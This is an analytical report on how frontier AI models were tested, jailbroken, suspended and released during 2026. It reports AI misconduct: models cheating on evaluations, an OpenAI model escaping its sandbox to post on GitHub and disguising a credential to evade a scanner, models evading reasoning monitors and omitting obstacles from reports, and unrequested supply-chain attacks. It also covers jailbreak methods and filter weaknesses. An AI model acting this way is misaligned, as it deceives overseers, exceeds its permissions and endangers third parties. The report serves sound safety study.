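Like question sets, suites of practical tasks become saturated, meaning too easy to measure the best models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, by fitting a curve to its successes and failures. This method depends on having some tasks that are too hard for the model. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, its time horizon lies beyond them, and the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve.

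METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its suite had over 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model also cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

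| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each method of scoring cheating has a flaw. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding a hole in a test is itself a hacking skill. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

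METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The judgement was reasonable, but it depended on the developer's own data. Trends are also least reliable when a model makes an unusually large jump, which is when clearing it would be most dangerous.

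AISI is short of hard tasks too. Its suite of self-contained hacking tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI removed the limit. AISI keeps the limit so it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do.

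METR published results from a new suite of tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

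Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. Tests like these can still measure improvement, but people have to mark the results, which is slower and more subjective than automatic scoring.

These results support the opposite objection. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with automatic marking favour clear-cut tasks and so overstate how well models do in messy, real work. He may well be right about the average job, but an attacker can give a model the clear-cut parts of a task and do the rest himself. A company judging the risk of misuse therefore has to know what a model can do at its best.

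### Results without a pass mark

Even a thorough test can't show that a model is safe unless someone has decided which results would count against it. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic bring out too little of their models' abilities in testing. It also argues that the models often appear to perform well on the tests, but the companies don't explain why these results indicate safety.

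The criticism still applies to some recent releases. In November 2026, Anthropic published tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which teams of specialists used the model on difficult biological projects. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes several of the results. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, compared with 8.4 days in the test of an earlier model. Most participants thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without Mythos 5.2. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

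Anthropic decided the model was below CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons. The blog's author agreed but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the decision. The last result supports Anthropic's judgement, since a plan that would not work is little use to an attacker. But without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell when a series of small improvements has added up to a dangerous ability.

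Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading safety evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the testers measured and which claims the measurements support. The Mythos 5.2 trial measured graders' estimates of the time saved and the quality of written reports. These measurements support the claim that the model speeds up specialists' work, but saving 15 days of work doesn't show whether the model could replace the scarce experts in Anthropic's definition of CB-2.

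### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In one experimental training run at OpenAI, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

Suppose a model breaks a certain rule in 10% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers see violations 9.8% of the time. If it recognises 20.6%, they see 7.9%, which is still close enough to the true rate to be useful. But if it recognises 95%, they see only 0.5%, a twentieth of the true rate. A rise to 20.6% is therefore more worrying as a sign that training may push recognition higher than for the error it causes now. The true recognition rate may also be higher than the measured one, because a model may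 recognise a test without showing it.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is looking for. Models that did this a lot respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in use, so the tests could still rank them.

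A related problem is that a model might recognise a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately do worse than it could. Its low score would then look the same as a real lack of ability. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' hidden abilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes. These possibilities weaken any clearance that depends on low scores alone, especially for a model that is good at recognising tests, though they are not evidence that a particular model has underperformed on purpose.

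This makes good behaviour harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that newer Claude models used forbidden resources far less often than older ones in a recent Anthropic test. From that result alone, we can't tell whether the newer models behaved better or were better at recognising the bait.

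METR doesn't think ordinary tests before release can settle this, because outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Evaluators with such access may be able to compare a model's test results with records of its daily use.

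### What OpenAI's tests missed

Tests sometimes miss a behaviour because they are too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring and saw behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had not caught.

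In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site. After about an hour, the model found a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted its work on GitHub. The sandbox had seemed secure enough because earlier models had given up at that point.

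In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Each step could look harmless on its own, so a check on single actions would have missed their purpose.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

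Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) addresses a similar weakness in tests of chatbots' tendency to do harm, rather than their capabilities. A model may respond well to a user's first message and badly to the fifth, because people often work up gradually to a harmful request. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company therefore recommends testing longer conversations. It also wants developers to check automatic graders against human experts and publish the statistical uncertainty in their results.

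More realistic tests can themselves cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a restriction to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, though Anthropic says the effects were minimal. It has temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access and now monitors web-search tests as they happen. This is sensible, but tests without internet access may miss some of what a model would do with it.

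OpenAI responds to the charge that its tests miss things by saying that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It argues that developers should begin with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause or withdraw a model. The July case is good evidence for this, because monitored use revealed problems that the tests had missed. Real work includes conflicting instructions and odd obstacles that a test designer might not think of, and a model is less likely to treat it as a test.

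However, even limited use inside a company can have effects outside it. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries used its method. This did no harm, but if the submission had contained something dangerous, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

A period of use without serious incidents also has the same statistical limits as a run of failed attempts. If 1,000 monitored sessions pass without a serious incident, the true rate could still be about 0.3% per session. At that rate, a million sessions after a public release would lead to about 3,000 incidents. Developers can reduce this danger by widening access in stages, since each stage provides enough evidence to justify a somewhat larger one.

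Monitored use reveals much less about misuse. OpenAI's employees were trying to get their work done, and the model went too far while helping them. Presumably none of them was trying to build a weapon, so months of such use could fail to show how much the model would help someone who was.

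## Can safeguards make a dangerous capability acceptable to deploy?

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to anyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer networks. Because both had the same underlying capability, Anthropic could call Fable 5 safe for the public only if its safeguards worked. Three days after the release, the US government decided that they did not work well enough.

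Company policies leave a lot of room for this kind of disagreement. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently."

### How the layers work together

Developers use several layers of protection because each one sometimes fails. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they limit who may use which version. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers during the conversation and block those that look dangerous. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which read the model's internal signals while it writes and can interrupt it. Staff and software review past conversations for patterns of misuse, and the company can restrict or close an account.

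These layers cover different weaknesses. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time may miss an attacker who spreads a project over twenty conversations. A later review can connect them, but only after the attacker has the answers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations and applied stricter settings to accounts it considered higher-risk.

Layered safeguards give less protection when they fail on the same requests. Suppose a model refuses 90% of disguised harmful requests and a filter catches 95% of them. If the two fail independently, 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, get through. But a disguise that gets past the model may also get past the filter. If half of the requests that get past the model also get past the filter, 5% get through, ten times as many. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), an account of findings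 from the International AI Safety Report, describes tests in which layered protections failed because attackers wrote prompts to defeat each filter in turn.

A developer also has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it. Cybersecurity makes this hard, since a defender and a thief may want the same thing. After Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber filters use:

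| Kind of request | Examples | What Anthropic wants the filters to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
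| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

As a safety margin, the filter also blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would annoy legitimate users.

A company has to be more selective about closing accounts than about refusing requests. Suppose users send a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. The company can refuse all of these requests, but if it closed every flagged account, about 99 in 100 would belong to innocent people. It therefore has to wait for a pattern of flagged requests before closing an account,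 which gives an attacker a few attempts first.

### Why a block rate is not a risk estimate

If a safeguard blocks each attempt with probability b, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − bⁿ.

For a filter that stops 99% of attempts, 100 tries give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Share of attempts blocked | Chance of a success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
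|---|---|---|---|
| 91.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

In the earlier formula for attacks, N × a × u, a is the share of people who get useful help despite the safeguards. A block rate can't be used to read off a directly, because it measures the share of requests that are blocked. Suppose safeguards block 99% of requests, and every attacker makes 100 independent attempts and needs only one answer. About 63% of attackers will then get help, so assuming that only 1% do would underestimate the danger 63-fold.

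Closing accounts can restore much of the protection. If the company closes an account after its fifth blocked request, an attacker facing the 99% filter has a 4.9% chance of getting an answer before losing the account. The attacker would need about twenty accounts to have a 63% chance, and opening them takes time and money and may attract attention.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A filter may block the same request every time, or an attacker may learn from each refusal and do better on the next attempt.

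An attacker may also need more than one dangerous answer. Suppose an attack requires five separate answers and the attacker gets one try at each. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the probability of getting all five is one in ten billion. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. If it succeeds three times in four, the attacker gets all five answers 24% of the time. This is why developers worry much more about universal jailbreaks than about a trick that produces one forbidden reply.

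### Testing by trying to break in

A block rate also depends on which attacks the testers tried. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that Anthropic tested one set of filters against 10,000 jailbreak prompts and found that they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra therefore answered about a fifth as many. The result covers only the model's own refusals, so the separate filters should stop some of the remaining 8.5%. But OpenAI chose the attacks, and outsiders may think of others.

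FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tested four models the same way in July 2026. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), researchers combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones per model. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity.

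| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |

Cost is a more useful measure than a block rate because it can be compared with an attacker's budget. A cost of $14,200 might deter a bored teenager but would not deter a ransomware gang. The two models that FAR.AI could not break could still be vulnerable to other attacks. No successes in 1,500 attempts means that fewer than about 0.2% of attacks of this kind would work, and FAR.AI deliberately used basic, public techniques. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that got one of those two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks.

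The gap between the models also matters for policy, because an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5 for the price of a dinner. Strong safeguards on one product therefore protect the public only from capabilities that its weaker rivals lack. That difference in capability was the main issue when the government took Fable 5 off the market.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. Internal and external testers spent 1,000 hours attacking the model and found no universal jailbreak, according to the news site CyberScoop.

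Researchers at Amazon then found a way past one of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon first shared its findings with Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with US officials as part of a broader concern about what the most advanced models can do.

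On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

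**The government's reasons.** The order gave no specific details of the danger, as Anthropic complained the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials gave their reasons mainly through the press. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. If so, Fable 5 was as dangerous as the version that Anthropic had considered too risky for the public.

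A senior official also accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response. The government says the company dismissed the first warnings, even though officials had told it that this release would be the first test of the June executive order. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

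According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Amazon's report had also convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to dangerous abilities were imminent. That forecast could justify urgent testing, but a finding about the danger on 12 June required evidence of what people could already do.

Anthropic replied that the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers already had. It repeated the work with other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. On this account, the Amazon researchers had unlocked routine defensive work that the filter blocks as a safety margin, and no capability unique to Mythos 5.

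Anthropic also objected to the standard. No developer can make a model immune to every jailbreak, and the company had warned at launch that people would find some. It said that a rule of recalling products over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). She did not think the researchers had demonstrated a real jailbreak. *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes her argument that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would "only weaken the model for defense".

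Dozens of security specialists, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, they argued that models in the Mythos class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", so blocking them would take a tool from defenders while attackers kept using similar ones. Senator Mark Warner questioned the government's motives, given what he called its hostility toward Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

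### What the dispute turned on

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but weaker evidence about the bypass, which might also work for harder flaws. A useful test would apply the same technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can find but weaker models can't. Anthropic states that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart from weaker models, but it doesn't describe the test behind that conclusion. Fox Business reported that the technique exposed all of them, which contradicts Anthropic's account. Anthropic's account is more credible because Moussouris, who had read the report, supported it.

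The order also matched the danger poorly. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, yet the order restricted only foreign nationals, and Americans lost access because of a practical problem at Anthropic. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version that trusted partners were already using with fewer safeguards, so the discovery of a way around Fable 5's filters added no new information about it. The order makes more sense as a way to get Anthropic's attention, which is roughly how officials described it.

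In the government's favour, it had to act before anyone could finish a careful study. Nobody outside a few companies knew how much of the model the technique unlocked, and if it unlocked everything, each day of delay could have led to break-ins at hospitals or banks. A suspension of a few days while independent testers checked would have been easy to defend, but this one lasted almost three weeks.

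The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it.

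Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier will block new ones. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier causes more false alarms in ordinary coding, as Moussouris had predicted.

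When the filter blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block it too, the user may get much the same answer. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the new filter did very little for public safety. Its main value was probably that it let the government end the suspension.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This seems at odds with the suspension, since the old safeguards were in place when the government acted. The statement is also Anthropic's summary of CAISI's tests, and press accounts such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* rely on it. The summary omits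 how many attacks CAISI tried, how many succeeded and how much skill they took.

Amazon never published its report and declined to discuss its talks with officials. The government did not publish technical evidence for the order, and Anthropic's account of the new filter gives no figure for the increase in false alarms. There were good reasons to keep the method secret, but Amazon could have disclosed how hard the flaws were, and CAISI could have disclosed its success rates, without helping an attacker. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the affair "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The proposed FRONTIER Act would at least have required a written finding, with the main reasons, for a final emergency order.

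### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that "jailbreak" could mean anything from a harmless forbidden reply to full control of the model. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, then drafted a scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), on which each level is several times more serious than the one below. It adds up scores for four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
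- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

If the answer to the question about existing tools is "no further", scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum. Reviewers may raise it, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they may not lower it.

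Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it just before then, the score would have been high. Finding it today scores zero, because every security scanner can do the same. The scale therefore measures marginal risk, so the same jailbreak gets a lower score as open-weight models improve, even though attackers are no less dangerous.

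On Anthropic's account of the facts, Amazon's finding would score zero. Sceptics will notice that Anthropic helped write a scale that would have cleared its own product, which the government suspended. Its competitors also took part, which is some protection, but they sell similar models and also want to avoid recalls. The scale would still have been useful in June, because both sides would have had to state what they thought the bypass could do beyond existing tools, and a third party could have tested those claims.

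The Frontier Model Forum took up the idea in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes version 1.0 of the Forum's framework, which scores four similar factors from zero to three and combines them into a rating from low to critical. Of these, the gain over existing tools again matters most. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the system before then. Neither scale specifies when a government should take a model off the market. Each rating also covers only one jailbreak, so a model with fifty minor jailbreaks could look the same as a model with one.

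### Releasing GPT-6 Astra with its filters on

OpenAI faced a harder version of Anthropic's problem because it had classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. It began releasing the model on 3 September with the most dangerous functions restricted. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version was limited to defensive work, such as security code review, and would not write attack code. Approved users in a programme called Daybreak would get more of the model's abilities over time. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, some cybersecurity customers had access on the first day and other paying customers followed, but the free and cheapest plans were excluded.

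On 28 September AISI reported on simulated tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people then install) without being asked to, on targets outside its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

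AISI removed a layer of protection from an earlier version of the model and tested it in a situation AISI chose, so the 29% figure does not measure how often the public version attacks somebody's software. The test shows what could happen if someone stole the model, or if the classifiers failed or were absent, as they may be in some internal uses. It also shows that the model's training did not reliably keep it within its task.

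Because AISI ran its test with the filters off, we don't know how many of the attacks they would have stopped. OpenAI's block rates don't establish that the filters would have stopped nearly all of them, because those rates come from tests in which a person asks for something forbidden. In AISI's test the request was innocent, so a filter that checks only the user's words would have nothing to catch. It would have to recognise the attack from the model's own actions, some of which may look like ordinary programming. Running the same simulation with the filters on and comparing the two results would measure what the filters contribute.

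### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

This was a judgement about behaviour. OpenAI could release GPT-6 Astra by blocking some dangerous uses, because a request for attack code differs from a request for a spreadsheet. It could not do the same with GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that exceeds its instructions may do so during a legitimate task, such as building the spreadsheet. Blocking certain topics or banning malicious users would not prevent that. The remaining options are to limit what the model can access, monitor its actions, or train it further, and OpenAI chose to wait.

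The contrast isn't clear-cut, because GPT-6 Astra also went beyond its task in AISI's testing. OpenAI released one model with that tendency and withheld the next, and its explanation includes no measure of how much worse the withheld model was. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI is willing to delay a product, but they can't tell what would make it do so again.

### OpenAI's release stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, sets out how the company now moves a model towards the public. There are three stages, and a model needs a safety review before it advances:

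1. In research, the model trains and works inside sandboxes with no live internet access. OpenAI does not yet trust the model's behaviour at this stage, so it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring. It also sets teams of its strongest models to look for ways out.
2. In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of the same document, notes that it may then reach the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems. OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on real-time monitoring.
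3. In external deployment, customers get access, with system-level controls on what they and the model can do.

Many of these safeguards were responses to failures. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes alone. On 20 September a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. That is fast for a human organisation, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

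The stages are sensible because no test finds everything. Their weak point is the review between them, which OpenAI describes too loosely to stop a company in a hurry. OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access, and says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decision.

### The grounds for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version to reach customers, nearly two months later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens by describing better documents, cleaner code and lower prices. The case for the model's safety is in the system card, which thezvi quotes and criticises at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

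OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It also classed the model as High in AI self-improvement, a first for a model it had released to the public. OpenAI justified the release by arguing that the model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. These include tighter containment in training, more monitoring for misbehaviour, and a rule that only a small, separately approved group called Daybreak Red may use the version with fewer cyber refusals.

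Matching GPT-6 Astra is reassuring only if that model's behaviour was acceptable. GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse in one respect, as it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to the user. This is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the remaining problem was small, or small enough with more monitoring, but the release does not mean that it had fixed the fault.

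Some of the safeguards also looked weaker. OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had slipped and adjusted what the model refuses, but thezvi thinks this only partly solved the problem. The model showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi concludes that such monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most. That conclusion is stronger than the results support because, as he accepts, monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch some attempts at sabotage.

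These results cast less doubt on the access limits than on any other protection OpenAI added. A person outside Daybreak Red can't switch to the more permissive version, regardless of how the model behaves when it recognises a test or what it leaves out of its reasoning. But limiting who may use the cyber functions doesn't protect an ordinary customer whose assistant reports a job as finished and omits the part that went wrong.

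## Where present findings and forecasts have disagreed

Developers deciding whether to release a model have to predict what people will do with it and whether the safeguards will hold. Researchers can now compare some earlier forecasts with what happened. Models often gained abilities sooner than experts expected, but nobody has shown that those abilities led to the disasters experts associated with them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, a situation that most rules about releasing models barely cover.

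### Abilities that arrived early

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys specialists and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The table compares their forecasts on four FRI questions with the results.

| Question | When FRI asked | Typical forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will a model match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test? | Before April 2025 | After 2030 | OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025 |
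| What will be the best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems? | November to December 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
| How long a software task will a model complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026? | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| What share of novices using mid-2025 models will finish three core laboratory tasks? | Before the trial's results came out | 27% | 5.2% |

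The virology question comes from a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. FRI asked them how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028, and how their answers would change if tests in the first quarter of 2026 showed that models had reached various abilities. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models matched the best virology team. Most experts expected such abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. According to FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, models have probably also reached a second of these abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

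The 1.5% estimate does not show that o3 itself raised the yearly risk to that level. People who expected a model to match virologists after 2030 would take a match by early 2026 as a sign that AI was advancing much faster in general, and part of the increase in their estimates may reflect that. A later survey offers some evidence for this reading. When Parry and colleagues asked a similar question after o3's result, the median was still 0.3%. We would expect a higher figure if forecasters had thought that o3's score alone made an epidemic five times as likely. The comparison is loose, though, because they surveyed a different group and their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

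The experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was more clearly wrong. They had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. Five successes in 15 are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%, so the score is weak evidence of how much programming ability had improved.

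The time-horizon forecast went out of date while the survey was still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the longest time horizon of any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The median expert did not expect a model to reach eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. Even at the slower of the two trends described earlier, a doubling every seven months, a model would reach eight hours in early 2027. Progress may slow down, as the experts presumably expected.

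These misses are part of a longer pattern. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that specialists and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. Subject expertise doesn't seem to help much. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Posts about survey highlights tend to feature surprises, so we can't infer from these examples how often forecasts of AI progress are too low.

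### A cyber trend that kept getting faster

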